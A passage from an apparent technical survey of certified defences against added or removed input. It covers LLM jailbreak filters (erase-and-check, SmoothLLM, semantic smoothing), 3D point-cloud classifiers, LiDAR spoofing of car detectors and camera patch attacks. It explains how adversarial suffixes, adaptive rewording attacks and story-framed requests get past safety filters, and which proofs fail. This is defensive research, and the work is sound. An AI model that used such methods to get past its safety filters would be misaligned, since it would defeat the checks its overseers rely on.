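A rate that rises with length could also make large payloads more effective. Suppose an attacker appends 1,000,000 bytes to a program of 250,000. With a fixed rate of 99.5%, each remnant still contains about 1,250 original bytes and 5,000 appended ones. If the rate instead rises so that each remnant has 1,250 bytes in total, only about 250 of them are original. When RS-Del kept about that many bytes of a typical program, its accuracy was 83.7% even without an attack. The attacks on AdaptDel's text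 classifiers changed only individual words or characters, so they did not test this weakness.

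## Text added to prompts for language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and some also run a safety filter, a classifier that reads each prompt before the model answers it. An attacker can keep the request and add text until the filter passes it or the model answers it, which researchers call a jailbreak. The added text need not make sense to a reader, and automated searches can produce any amount of it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites one such search that cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to as low as 16% by adding only 20 tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads).

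The certificates for text classifiers cover too few words to stop attacks that add text to prompts. The harmful requests in AdvBench, the test set that Kumar and colleagues used, average 16 tokens, so the added text is longer than the request. Certifying 20 added tokens by random deletion, as in CERT-ED, would require a deletion rate of at least 96.6%, which would leave about half a token of the request on average.

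### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues replace the vote with a stricter rule. Their procedure, erase-and-check, deletes tokens systematically, runs a safety filter on each remnant, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. For text added at the end, it works like this:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
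3. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

If the attacker appended 20 tokens and d is at least 20, one remnant is the original request, word for word. The attacker's text is absent from that remnant and cannot influence the filter's verdict on it. So if the filter flags the plain request, erase-and-check must flag the altered prompt. For a whole set of harmful prompts and any added text of up to d tokens, this gives

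share of altered prompts flagged by erase-and-check ≥ share of plain prompts flagged by the filter.

The defender can therefore measure the certified detection rate on plain harmful prompts, without running any attack. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, a general language model used to classify each prompt, flagged 92% of the 520 AdvBench prompts. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, flagged all 120 held-out test prompts. Without the erasing step, 12 well-chosen tokens cut DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

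This rule is the extreme case of the lowered thresholds used in malware detection, because a single remnant flagged as harmful is enough for a "harmful" verdict. It guarantees nothing about safe prompts. A majority vote over the same remnants would do much worse. Kumar and colleagues prove that with d = 20 it could certify at most 10 added tokens, and fewer if the filter recognises only a few shortened versions of the request. Most versions of a 16-token request with half the words removed are no longer harmful.

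The proof treats the attacked prompt as the tokens of the request plus some new tokens, but a server receives text and splits it into tokens itself. If someone adds "shop" directly to the end of "Explain how tides work", the last word becomes "workshop", which may be a single token. Deleting whole tokens then cannot recover the original sentence. Kumar and colleagues consider added text that splits a token, but not text that merges with one. Deleting characters instead of tokens would solve this problem but require more checks.

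### The number of checks and the false alarms

An attacker can also insert text in the middle of the request, or in several places. The defender then has to check a separate version with each block, or combination of blocks, that the attacker might have added deleted. The table gives the number of versions to check for a 16-token request with 20 added tokens, when d is 20.

| Where the added tokens may be | Growth with prompt length n | Versions to check |
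|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | nd | 531 |
| In two blocks, each of up to 20 tokens | (nd)² | about 62,000 |
| Anywhere, singly or together | n^d | about 55 billion |

With DistilBERT, checking for one inserted block took 0.30 seconds per prompt on a graphics card, whether d was 20 or 30. The time did not grow because the safe prompts in the test averaged only 14 tokens, so a larger d left little more to delete. A 1,000-token prompt has about 19,800 versions when d is 20, which would take about a minute to check at the same speed. Checking for scattered tokens took 28 seconds on the short prompts, even when d was 6.

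Every additional check is another chance to flag a safe prompt. For example, deleting the last word of "Explain how to build a bomb shelter" leaves a harmful request. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would flag 2% of safe prompts and 531 checks would flag 41%. The measured rates are lower, partly because the versions of one prompt resemble each other. Kumar and colleagues also prepared the filters for fragments by training DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts and telling Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was too short or incomplete.

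With d = 20 and text added at the end, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. With one inserted block, DistilBERT still passed 98.3%, but Llama 2 became much slower and less accurate when deletions exceeded 12 tokens. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts, which were questions such as how solar energy works. These are easy to tell apart from AdvBench's blunt commands, so the false alarm rate could be much higher on long or borderline prompts.

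Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught over 90% of prompts with 20-token suffixes and took 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it has no certificate. If only the exact original request had triggered the filter, the check would have caught about 30% of the prompts, so these attacks evidently often failed once part of the suffix was missing.

### SmoothLLM and the assumption that attacks are fragile

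*SmoothLLM* (2023) also relies on the fact that adversarial suffixes often fail when some of their characters change. The defender makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the chat model on every copy. A judge program marks each response as jailbroken or not, and the defender returns a response that agrees with the majority. In the original experiments, changing 10% of a suffix's characters cut the success rate of automatically generated suffixes to below 1% for two of the three kinds of change.

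Based on this observation, the certificate assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak always fails once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. The defender can then calculate how often a randomly altered copy of the prompt has at least k changes in the suffix. Suppose a 240-character prompt ends with a 100-character suffix, and each copy has 24 changed characters. On average, 10 of them fall in the suffix, and at least 6 do so in 97.8% of copies. If the suffix is 6-unstable, the attack almost certainly loses a vote over ten copies.

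SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only for fragile suffixes, whereas the guarantee for erase-and-check holds for every possible added text of up to d tokens. The defender cannot know whether a new suffix is fragile, because that depends on what the attacker writes and how the chat model reacts to it. An attacker can look for text that survives SmoothLLM's changes.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters each. The attacks' success rate fell steadily as more characters changed, but did not reach zero. For random character swaps on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

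success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which levels off at 1.3%. They therefore replace the strict assumption with a probabilistic one, under which the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. For an ε of 5%, the curve gives k = 6. In the 240-character example, a single copy then defeats the attack with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. By their formula, the vote succeeds with a probability of 99.5% for two copies and 99.998% for ten. Their target was 95%, for which they recommend ten copies.

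The formula requires ε to hold for each suffix, but the curve gives an average over many suffixes. Suppose 95% of suffixes never work after six changes and the other 5% always do. The average success rate is 5%, as in the example, but 5% of attacks succeed no matter how many copies the defender makes. Voting corrects for random variation between copies of one prompt, but not for a suffix that still works after the changes. An attacker who tests suffixes in advance will choose the ones that do.

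Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume the attacker does not adapt to the defence. They also note that the fitted curve may not carry over to other attacks or models. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, needed a higher k for the same ε.

SmoothLLM also affects ordinary users, because every copy of a prompt contains errors. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that these character changes can stop the model from understanding harmless questions, and proposes rewrites that preserve the meaning instead.

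### Keeping the template and hiding the rest

Masking whole tokens would make the overlap argument apply again, and that argument requires no assumption about how the attack behaves. But masking could also remove parts of the prompt that a chat model needs, such as the application's instructions before the user's message and the markers that show where each turn begins and ends. A model that loses these markers may stop working properly.

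Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, always keep these structural tokens and hide only part of the user's message. In their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, the defender randomly keeps k of the message's N tokens and blocks the model from attending to the others, so the kept tokens stay at their original positions. The base classifier is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, further trained on messages with hidden tokens to either refuse or comply. The certificate states that the majority verdict will not change if an attacker replaces r tokens in the message. They compute the bound on the vote from 100,000 masked versions of each prompt.

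The stated condition for the certificate is wrong. If ρ is the probability that all r replaced tokens are hidden, the theorem requires the winner's lead over the runner-up to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but its proof gives 2 − 2ρ, as does the ordinary overlap argument. In the recommended setting, 70% of the tokens stay visible, so ρ is 0.3 for one replaced token. The theorem would then certify any prediction with a lead above 40% against that change. The correct condition requires a lead above 140%, which is impossible, so there is no certificate.

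The method can certify at most one replaced token when 30% of the tokens are visible, and at most six when 10% are visible. The paper reports median radii of 21 and 28 tokens for these settings, and 8 for the recommended setting. Even the incorrect condition allows at most seven tokens at the recommended setting with 100,000 samples, so it does not explain the reported 8.

The proof also assumes that both messages have the same length, although the paper's threat model includes inserted tokens and the strongest attack in its tests adds a suffix.

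#### What protects the kept tokens

The certificate assumes that the attacker cannot alter the structural tokens, but the smoothing step does not enforce this. These tokens are visible in every version, so an attacker who could change one might overturn a unanimous vote. The application must therefore protect them by building the template itself, recording which tokens came from the user, and treating anything in the message that looks like a marker as ordinary text. If the defender recognised structure by how it looks in the finished prompt, a user could write text that the defence would never hide. Padding by section table has the same weakness in program files, because the attacker can edit the table.

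Cheng and colleagues do not discuss text from other sources, such as web pages or documents that an application adds to the prompt. An outsider may have written part of this text, so it belongs with the tokens that the defender hides. Including this text there lengthens the part of the prompt that can be masked and may remove information that the model needs to answer.

#### Measured results

In the paper's tests, the strongest attack on the unprotected model succeeded 84.2% of the time. With 70% of tokens visible, the success rate was 1.2%, compared with 3.5% for SmoothLLM and 12.4% for erase-and-check. The paper does not describe attacks optimised against the smoothed model. It also gives conflicting accuracy figures for the recommended setting on harmless questions, 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, although both should refer to the same exam-question benchmark, MMLU. In the second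 table, accuracy was 34.2% with 10% of tokens visible, a setting that could certify some robustness. Guessing among four options would give 25%. A defender could avoid much of this loss of accuracy by using the masked versions only to decide whether to refuse, and giving the full message to a separate model that writes the answer.

### Swapping in synonyms and clustering the results

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) smooths by replacing words instead of hiding them. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The defender makes 1,000 variants, each keeping a random selection of these words and replacing the others with similar ones from a dictionary or a list of related words. A clustering algorithm groups the variants by meaning. The defender keeps the largest group, classifies its members and takes the majority label. Choosing the replacements without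 a language model made the method about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier one that used a model to fill the gaps.

The paper's experiments cover sentiment, news topics and school mathematics problems, so its certificate applies to class labels and numerical answers, although the abstract also mentions jailbreak defence. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier, the average certified radius was 3.51 words on AG News, 1.58 on the film review sentences of SST2 and 1.16 on the mathematics problems, compared with 2.78, 1.24 and 0.80 for RanMASK on the same shortened inputs.

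These radii are not proven. The certificate multiplies the overlap argument's loss by a factor γ, which the paper estimates from the winner's vote share, the same flawed method RanMASK uses. The proof also requires that two texts give identical variants whenever every altered word has been replaced, but each replacement is a synonym of the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "good" to "dull", the variants of the original contain words like "fine" in that place, and those of the altered text contain words like "boring". SAFER avoids this error by counting how many replacements two words have in common.

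Clustering and shortening also weaken the argument. Clustering discards some variants, so the calculated overlap probability no longer applies to the remaining ones. The radius applies to the shortened input, not the full text. An attacker who edits one word of the full text might change which words the language model keeps, and the certificate would not cover that.

The table compares the guarantees. It uses the corrected condition for Certified Semantic Smoothing and, for CluCERT, the conditions its proof would need.

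| Method | What is guaranteed | Conditions | Model runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | The filter still flags the prompt | The attacker only adds tokens, at most d, and the filter flags the plain request | d + 1 filter runs for text at the end, about nd for one block |
| SmoothLLM, original | The majority of responses are not jailbroken, with a calculated probability | Any k changed characters in the suffix stop the attack | N full responses, for example 10 |
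| SmoothLLM, probabilistic | The same | k changed characters stop each attack with probability 1 − ε or more | N full responses |
| Certified Semantic Smoothing | The majority verdict to refuse or comply | The attacker replaces tokens, adds none and cannot touch the template | 100,000 |
| CluCERT | A class label or an answer | Replacements ignore the original word, γ is correct, and clustering and shortening do not change the odds | Up to 1,000, plus runs to rank the words |

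### Requests with nothing to delete

All of these methods check for harm that remains after the attacker's additions are removed. An attacker can instead rewrite the request itself, for example as a scene in a story. The prompt then contains no added block, and every remnant is part of a fluent text that a filter may classify as harmless. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

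Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used 100 jailbreak prompts in ordinary language, collected from more than 40 public sources. With erase-and-check, the attacks succeeded equally often however many tokens the defender deleted. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees detection only when the filter flags the request that remains after deletion. SmoothLLM's character changes made some attacks more successful than they were without a defence, possibly because misspelled words no longer trigger the model's training to refuse.

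The prompts in that audit were not written with any particular defence in mind. An adaptive attack, which uses the defended system's answers to improve the next attempt, is a harder test. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) ran PAIR in this way against several defences. In the four settings tested, the attack got past erase-and-check 12%, 2%, 6% and 10% of the time, and past SmoothLLM 60%, 8%, 28% and 40% of the time. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports that SmoothLLM's designers found no stronger attack when they first tried to adapt one. Even then, the defence only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

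Erase-and-check resisted the adaptive attack better, but the same comparison found that it made the model much less helpful to ordinary users.

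## Points added to or removed from 3D point clouds

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in space, whereas a program file or a text is a sequence. A laser scanner builds a point cloud by sending out light pulses and recording where each one hits a surface. Software can also sample points from the surface of a digital model. Each point has three coordinates and sometimes further values such as colour. Classifiers such as PointNet, a widely used neural network, take the points of a single object and return a label such as "chair", regardless of the order of the points.

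An attacker can add, delete, or move points, and a perturbation attack may combine all three. Moving a point amounts to deleting it and adding another, but the certificates for point clouds count it as one change. If the original cloud has n points, the altered cloud has t, and the two share s points, the number of changes is max(n, t) − s. For example, an attacker who moves 48 of 2,048 points and adds 12 produces a cloud of 2,060 points that shares 2,000 with the original, which makes 60 changes.

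### Drawing a few points at random

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) gave the first certificate that covers all four attacks. The defender draws k of the n points at random, runs the base classifier on them, repeats this many times and takes the majority label. This is Levine and Feizi's ablation, except that the defender leaves out the other points instead of replacing them with a placeholder.

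Suppose a cloud has 2,048 points, each draw keeps 16, and 90% of all possible draws get the label "chair" while the rest get "table". The label survives each of these attacks, and one more change of the same kind would end the guarantee:

- **Moving 64 points.** By the overlap argument, at most 39.94% of the draws can switch from "chair" to "table", which leaves "chair" with 50.06%.
- **Adding 76 points.** About 55.7% of the draws from the larger cloud contain no added point. These have the same distribution as draws from the original, so 90% of them still say "chair", which is 50.1% of the total.
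- **Deleting 195 points.** Every draw from the smaller cloud was also a possible draw from the original, where such draws made up 20.05% of the total. In the worst case, the 10% that said "table" are all among them, and "chair" keeps (20.05 − 10) / 20.05, or 50.1%.

One condition covers every mixture of changes. Let p be the winning label's share of the vote and p′ the strongest rival's share. Let S = C(s, k) / C(n, k) be the share of the original draws that use only shared points, and let T = C(t, k) / C(n, k) be the number of possible draws from the altered cloud divided by the number from the original. The label is safe if

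p − p′ > 1 + T − 2S.

In this example, moving points is the worst case, so the certified radius is 64 against an attacker who can add, remove and move points. If the attacker only moves points, T is 1 and the condition is the one from the ordinary overlap argument.

Liu and colleagues estimated p and p′ from 10,000 draws with an error rate of 0.01%. With these settings, a 90% vote in the sample certifies 61 moved points instead of 64, and a unanimous vote certifies 86.

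### Why the bound is exact for sets

The proof for sequences can be loose because new bytes may match old ones and different deletions can leave the same sequence. Neither happens in a set, because its points are all distinct. Each selection of k points can arise in only one way, and an added point is by definition one that the original lacked.

A selection of k points that includes a removed point can come only from the original cloud, and one that includes an added point can come only from the altered cloud. Every other selection can come from either, with probability 1 / C(n, k) in the original and 1 / C(t, k) in the altered cloud. The ratio of these probabilities is the same for all such selections, so finding the worst case by Neyman–Pearson sorting, which is intractable for byte sequences, requires only the counts n, t and s.

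Liu and colleagues prove that certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about the base classifier. Their proof constructs a classifier that matches the observed vote shares but fails one change beyond the radius. It gives the winning label to every selection that includes a lost point and the rival label to every selection that includes a new one. A real network would probably react less to small movements, since moving a point by a millimetre hardly changes the shape, but the certificate treats that movement the same as one across the room.

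### PointGuard on furniture and scanned rooms

Liu and colleagues tested PointGuard on two datasets. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 digital models of objects in 40 categories, each with 2,048 points, and 2,468 of the models are held out for testing. From ScanNet, a collection of depth-camera recordings of indoor scenes, they took 2,061 test objects in 16 categories. The base classifier was PointNet on ModelNet40 and DGCNN, a network that also uses each point's neighbours, on ScanNet. Both were trained on random samples of 16 points.

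On ModelNet40, PointGuard had a certified accuracy of 69.7% against 30 moved points. An existing attack of the same size reduced the accuracy of an undefended PointNet to 0%. PointGuard was slightly less accurate than the undefended network on unaltered clouds.

The paper compares its guarantees against point deletion with measured results for DUP-Net, a defence that removes outlying points and then refills the cloud.

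| Points deleted | PointGuard, certified accuracy | DUP-Net, accuracy under one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 57.7% |

A stronger attack could lower the figures in the right-hand column, but it could not lower those in the middle column by more than the small sampling error. Liu and colleagues mention that an earlier attack reached high success rates against DUP-Net.

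The paper also reports 0% certified accuracy at 30 moved points for Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian smoothing, but this is inevitable when a guarantee about total distance is converted into one about the number of moved points. ModelNet40 objects fit in a cube two units wide, so one point can move by up to 3.46 units. With the paper's noise level of 0.5 and 10,000 samples, even a unanimous vote certifies a distance of only about 1.5, which doesn't cover an arbitrary move of a single point.

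### Sorting points into groups with a hash

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes the sampling error by splitting the cloud into m separate groups, classifying each group once and taking the majority vote, much like the chunk vote for program files.

A chunk vote assigns bytes by their position in the file, but the points in a cloud have no fixed order, so PointCert assigns each point to one of m groups by its coordinates. The defender writes the coordinates as a string and applies MD5, a hash function that turns any text into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The remainder after dividing this number by m gives the group. Each point's assignment doesn't depend on the other points, so adding or deleting a point affects exactly one group. Moving a point changes its coordinates and usually its hash, so the point can switch groups, which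 affects two.

As with chunks, each affected group can reduce the lead by two votes. If the winner has M votes and the runner-up M′, the certified radius is

- (M − M′) / 2 for added or deleted points, and
- (M − M′) / 4 for moved points or any mixture,

rounded down. Ties go to whichever label comes first in a fixed list, and the lead counts as one vote smaller if the list favours the runner-up. For example, 400 groups might cast 300 votes for "chair" and 60 for "table". If a tie goes to "chair", the label is safe against 120 added or deleted points, or 60 moved ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bound is tight too, if the defender knows nothing about the base classifier.

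The certificate holds even though MD5 is public and cryptographers no longer consider it secure, because the formula already assumes that an attacker can choose coordinates that send each added point to a different group. The hash only has to spread the points evenly. When Zhang and colleagues replaced MD5 with a cruder hash based on the average of the coordinates, the group sizes became less equal and certified accuracy fell.

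The defender must, however, hash the points first. Software often centres a cloud or rescales it to a standard size before classifying it. If this happened before hashing, one added point far from the object would change the coordinates of every other point and could move them all to new groups. Rescaling each group separately after hashing is harmless.

### Whether separate groups beat random draws

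Zhang and colleagues kept all 10,000 points of each ModelNet40 object and divided them into 400 groups, an average of 25 points per group. Certified accuracy was 79% against any 50 changes. The formula gives the same accuracy against 100 added or deleted points, because both cases require a lead of 200 votes. Classifying a cloud took less than 0.51 seconds. They also ran tests on ScanObjectNN, which has 15 categories of real scanned objects.

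In the same comparison, PointGuard's certified accuracy at 50 changes was 0%. Zhang and colleagues chose 256 points per draw for PointGuard so that both methods would have similar accuracy without an attack. At that setting, PointGuard can't certify 50 changes for any cloud. The table gives the largest radius each method can reach on a cloud of 10,000 points, assuming a unanimous vote and no sampling error.

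| Method | Points per vote | Moved points | Added points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCert, 400 groups | about 25 | 100 | 200 |
| PointGuard, draws of 256 | 256 | 26 | 26 |
| PointGuard, draws of 25 | 25 | 273 | 280 |

When the clouds are equally small, the maximum number of added points that can be certified is higher with random draws than with PointCert's groups. An attacker can place each added point in a different PointCert group, so that every point affects another group. The attacker has no control over the random draws, and because some of them contain several added points, the points affect fewer draws in total.

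The earlier 69.7% also suggests that PointGuard would do much better than 0% with smaller draws. That result required a lead of about 42 percentage points. Draws of 16 points from a 10,000-point cloud seem likely to receive the same votes as draws from a 2,048-point cloud of the same object. If so, the same lead certifies 146 moved points, while PointCert with 400 groups can't certify more than 100. Zhang and colleagues found that PointGuard tolerates more changes with very small draws, but they report that its accuracy without an attack is then much lower.

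PointCert's clearer advantage is that its certificates are never wrong. PointGuard's error rate of 0.01% allows up to one false certificate in 10,000 classifications. A car that scans its surroundings ten times a second and classifies 20 objects each time makes 10,000 classifications in 50 seconds. Fixing PointGuard's random draws in advance doesn't help, because an attacker who knows them can, in the worst case, add one point that enters every draw.

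When an attacker deletes thousands of points, each of PointCert's separate groups is left with very few, while PointGuard still samples its full number. PointGuard was therefore more accurate than PointCert under the strongest deletion attack that Zhang and colleagues tried.

### When nobody can retrain the base classifier

As with program files, the base classifier has to train on reduced inputs to do well. In the PointGuard experiments, such training raised certified accuracy substantially. A company that buys access to someone else's classifier can't do this, so Zhang and colleagues compared three arrangements:

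1. The provider trains the classifier on whole clouds, and the customer applies the vote to it directly.
2. The provider trains the classifier on groups of points, as in the 79% result.
3. The provider trains it on whole clouds, and the customer puts a completion network in front of it, which turns each group of about 25 points into a full cloud.

Certified accuracy was highest when the provider trained on groups, lower with the completion network, and lowest when the customer applied the vote directly. The proof applies to all three, because the completion network and the classifier together count as one base classifier.

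The customer trains the completion network to rebuild the missing points and to produce clouds that the provider's classifier labels correctly. Training only for accurate reconstruction gave lower certified accuracy, while putting too much weight on the label distorted the shapes. A customer that can only query the classifier first trains a copy to imitate its answers, which gave similar certified accuracy. By default, the customer had labels for a quarter of its clouds. More labels helped, as did pretraining the completion network on other objects.

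### Moving every point a little

If an attacker shifts every point by a tiny amount, PointGuard and PointCert certify nothing, even if the object looks the same, because each shifted point counts as a change. In practice, both methods could well keep the right label, since the small subsets of points they classify would still be ordinary samples of the same shape.

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) addresses this attack with a method called FreqCert. Its certificates cover point movements up to a total L2 distance, the same measure used for the malware feature radius, and assume that the number of points stays fixed. On ModelNet40, with 1,024 points per object, the reported certificates reach a total distance of about 0.12, which allows one point to move by 0.12 units or every point to move by 0.00375. PointCert,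 by contrast, allows up to 100 points to move any distance.

FreqCert links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes patterns of variation over the resulting network, from slow ones that follow the overall shape to fast ones that follow fine detail. It keeps the 128 slowest patterns and finds which of them is strongest at each point. It then forms 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, each drawn mainly from points with similar strongest patterns, and takes a vote over the groups.

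The certificate doesn't follow from the proof. The proof is meant to show that small movements leave the same points in the same groups, and then concludes that the base classifier gives each group the same label. But the points in each group have moved, which may change the label. Suppose an attacker lifts the whole object by 0.003 units, a total movement of 0.096. The distances between points stay the same, and so do the groups. But a base classifier that outputs "table" whenever the average height exceeds 0.5 could change its label for every group whose average height was 0.499.

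The proof that the groups stay the same also contains an error. One step uses the inequality 2x + x² < x/2 for small positive x, which is false for every positive x.

Gaussian smoothing has a valid certificate for small movements of a fixed number of points. Zhou and colleagues report that it certified nothing beyond a total movement of 0.02 at a noise level of 0.5. By Cohen and colleagues' formula, a 60% share of the vote gives a radius of 0.127 at that level, so Zhou and colleagues' smoothed classifier can rarely have given the right label a majority. Liu and colleagues used the same noise level on ModelNet40 and found that Gaussian smoothing was about as accurate as PointGuard on unaltered clouds. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Zhou and colleagues had not trained their network on noisy clouds.

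FreqCert may still be useful as an uncertified defence. Under a gradient attack with a total movement of 1.25, about ten times the largest reported radius, its accuracy with DGCNN was 74.8%, compared with 68.6% for DUP-Net.

### Phantom cars and missing sectors

Self-driving cars use laser scanners (LiDAR) to find nearby vehicles and people. An attacker at the roadside can fire laser pulses synchronized with the scanner's, making it record false points or miss real ones. The attacker needs no access to the detector, the software that finds objects in the scan.

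In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated such attacks on 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset and tested nine detectors. To inject a phantom vehicle, they took 100 to 1,000 recorded points of a real vehicle and placed them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car, accounting for real surfaces that would hide them. To remove a vehicle, they deleted 90% to 100% of the points in a 10° to 60° sector aimed at it. They took the removal rates from other researchers' physical experiments, which found that a 20° sector is enough to erase every point of a distant vehicle.

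The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the nine detectors. A phantom counts as a success if the detector draws a box that closely matches it, and a removal counts if no box closely matches the real vehicle.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Parked phantom, 100–200 points | 14–23% |
| Parked phantom, 300–500 points | 26–49% |
| Parked phantom, 500–1,000 points | 32–54% |
| Removal, 10° sector (97% of points) | 68–90% |
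| Removal, 20° sector (all points) | 94–100% |
| Removal, 60° sector (90% of points) | 50–77% |

The 60° attack is weaker than the 20° one because the device spreads its pulses more thinly, so a tenth of the points survive. With those points, the best detector found half of the targeted vehicles.

Detectors that did better on unaltered scans resisted removal better but mistook phantom cars for real ones more often. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is a common training method that resembles the way phantom cars are made, in which developers paste the points of recorded vehicles into other scans to give the detector more examples. They didn't test this by training a detector without the pasted vehicles.

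Two other studies altered the points in software. *Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) applied changes of increasing severity to six detectors without optimising them against any detector. All six withstood the shifting of random points in random directions, but none withstood the next level, which moved random points towards the object's centre. An attacker may therefore not need to know anything about the detector.

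Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared two recent detectors with two older ones under five published attacks and found the recent ones just as vulnerable. On the nuScenes driving dataset, shifting points cut the average precision for cars (a combined measure of missed cars and false alarms) of CenterPoint, one of the older detectors, by 65.5%, compared with 15.1% for deleting points and 3.9% for adding them. The shifting attack uses the detector's internal parameters and moves points individually, which is far harder to do with a laser at the roadside than blanking out a sector.

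Chandorkar and colleagues also criticise the usual success count because it includes objects the detector would have missed anyway. The removal figures in *ATLAS* use this count, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effect. The near-total success of the 20° sector is hardly in doubt, though, since no points of the vehicle remain.

### One object's label and a whole street

These attacks use many more points than the certificates for point clouds can cover. The smallest phantom in *ATLAS* has 100 points. The certified radius depends on how many points the object has, and a vehicle in a street scan has far fewer than the 10,000 of a ModelNet40 object. If a car has 300 points and PointCert puts about 25 in each group, there are 12 votes, and even a unanimous vote covers only six added points or three moved ones. PointGuard with draws of 16 points covers at most 12 added or 12 moved points.

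More votes wouldn't help against the removal of a whole vehicle. A street with a hidden car and a street without one can produce the same scan, so any detector that uses only the scan must give the same answer for both. PointGuard's unlimited deletion radius under a unanimous vote doesn't apply either, because the defender needs at least k points to draw from.

PointGuard, PointCert and FreqCert certify the label of a single object already cut out of the scene. None of them covers the detection of objects in a whole scan or the removal of a sector. A detector has to decide how many objects there are and where, and an attacker's points can change how it separates them from the scene. If the attacker adds a phantom object to an empty road, there is also no original label for a certificate to preserve. *PointCert* mentions an extension of Gaussian smoothing by Fischer and colleagues that certifies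 segmentation, where the system labels every point in a cloud. This is closer to certifying a whole scene, but Gaussian smoothing requires the number of points to stay fixed.

A defender could instead aim for certified detection and raise an alarm when part of the scan is suspiciously empty. Removing every point in some directions also erases the road surface there, which a parked car or an empty lane does not do. The alarm would need to tolerate natural gaps, such as open sky or surfaces that reflect little light, and an attacker might avoid it by leaving a few points.

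A second sensor would also help if the detector used it to check the first. LoGoNet, one of the nine detectors in *ATLAS*, combines the scanner's data with camera images, in which the hidden car remains visible, but it still missed every target in the 20° attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that it uses the images to enrich the scanner's data without checking whether the two agree.

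## Objects hidden from camera-based detectors by patches

A printed pattern can hide an object from a camera-based detector, much as a roadside laser can hide a car from a scanner. Researchers have printed T-shirts with patterns that make person detectors miss the wearer. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) cites an experiment in which a physical patch hid objects far away from it.

### When two lists of boxes count as the same answer

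A classifier returns one label, so its votes are easy to count, but a detector returns a variable-length list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. If the defender hides the left part of a street scene, the detector may miss a car, draw a shorter box around a bus and list the other objects in a different order. Two copies of an image with different parts hidden will seldom produce identical lists, so a majority vote on whole lists would rarely have a winner.

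Certificates for detectors therefore cover one object at a time, and they need a rule for when a box still counts as finding that object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the reported box and the true box divided by the area they cover together. Detection benchmarks often require the right label and an IoU above 0.5. Certificates against hiding mostly use a weaker measure, intersection over area (IoA), which is the share of the true box that the reported box covers. A box around the left half of a bus scores 0.5 on both measures. A box around the whole picture has an IoA of 1 for every object in it, but its IoU with a small object is close to zero.

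Certified recall is the share of objects in a labelled test set that have a certificate. It depends on how confident the detector must be before it reports a box, so researchers state it at a fixed clean recall, the share of objects the detector finds in unaltered images. The calculation also needs the true boxes, so a detector in use cannot issue such a certificate for an object it may have missed.

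### An alarm for objects without a box

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a classifier that resists patches. The classifier only marks where the picture seems to contain an object of some kind:

1. The classifier is a BagNet, a network in which each output position depends on only 33 × 33 pixels. It turns a picture of 416 × 416 pixels into a grid of 48 × 48 positions, each with evidence for every kind of object.
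2. A window of 8 × 8 positions slides over the grid. The defence adds up the evidence in each window and marks the places where the total for some kind of object is high.
3. Each box from the ordinary detector erases the marks inside it.
4. If a dense cluster of marks is left over, the defence raises an alarm and withholds the boxes. Otherwise it returns the ordinary detector's list.

A patch of 32 × 32 pixels affects at most 64 of the 2,304 grid positions. The classifier counts negative evidence as zero, so the patch can remove the evidence at those positions but cannot reduce the evidence at the others. This applies the overlap argument inside a network, where each grid position acts as a version of the picture that keeps one small block.

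To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal first check that the defence finds it in the unaltered image. Then, for every allowed patch position, they set the evidence under the patch to zero and check that a dense cluster of evidence remains inside the object's box. If one remains at every position, the defence is guaranteed either to report a box covering part of the object or to raise an alarm, because an attacker who hides the object from the ordinary detector leaves a cluster that no box accounts for.

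An attacker's patch can make the ordinary detector report one huge box around the whole picture. That box erases every mark, so no alarm sounds. Each object lies inside a reported box, as this guarantee requires, but the output doesn't show where any object is, and the box's label may be wrong.

#### The cost of false alarms

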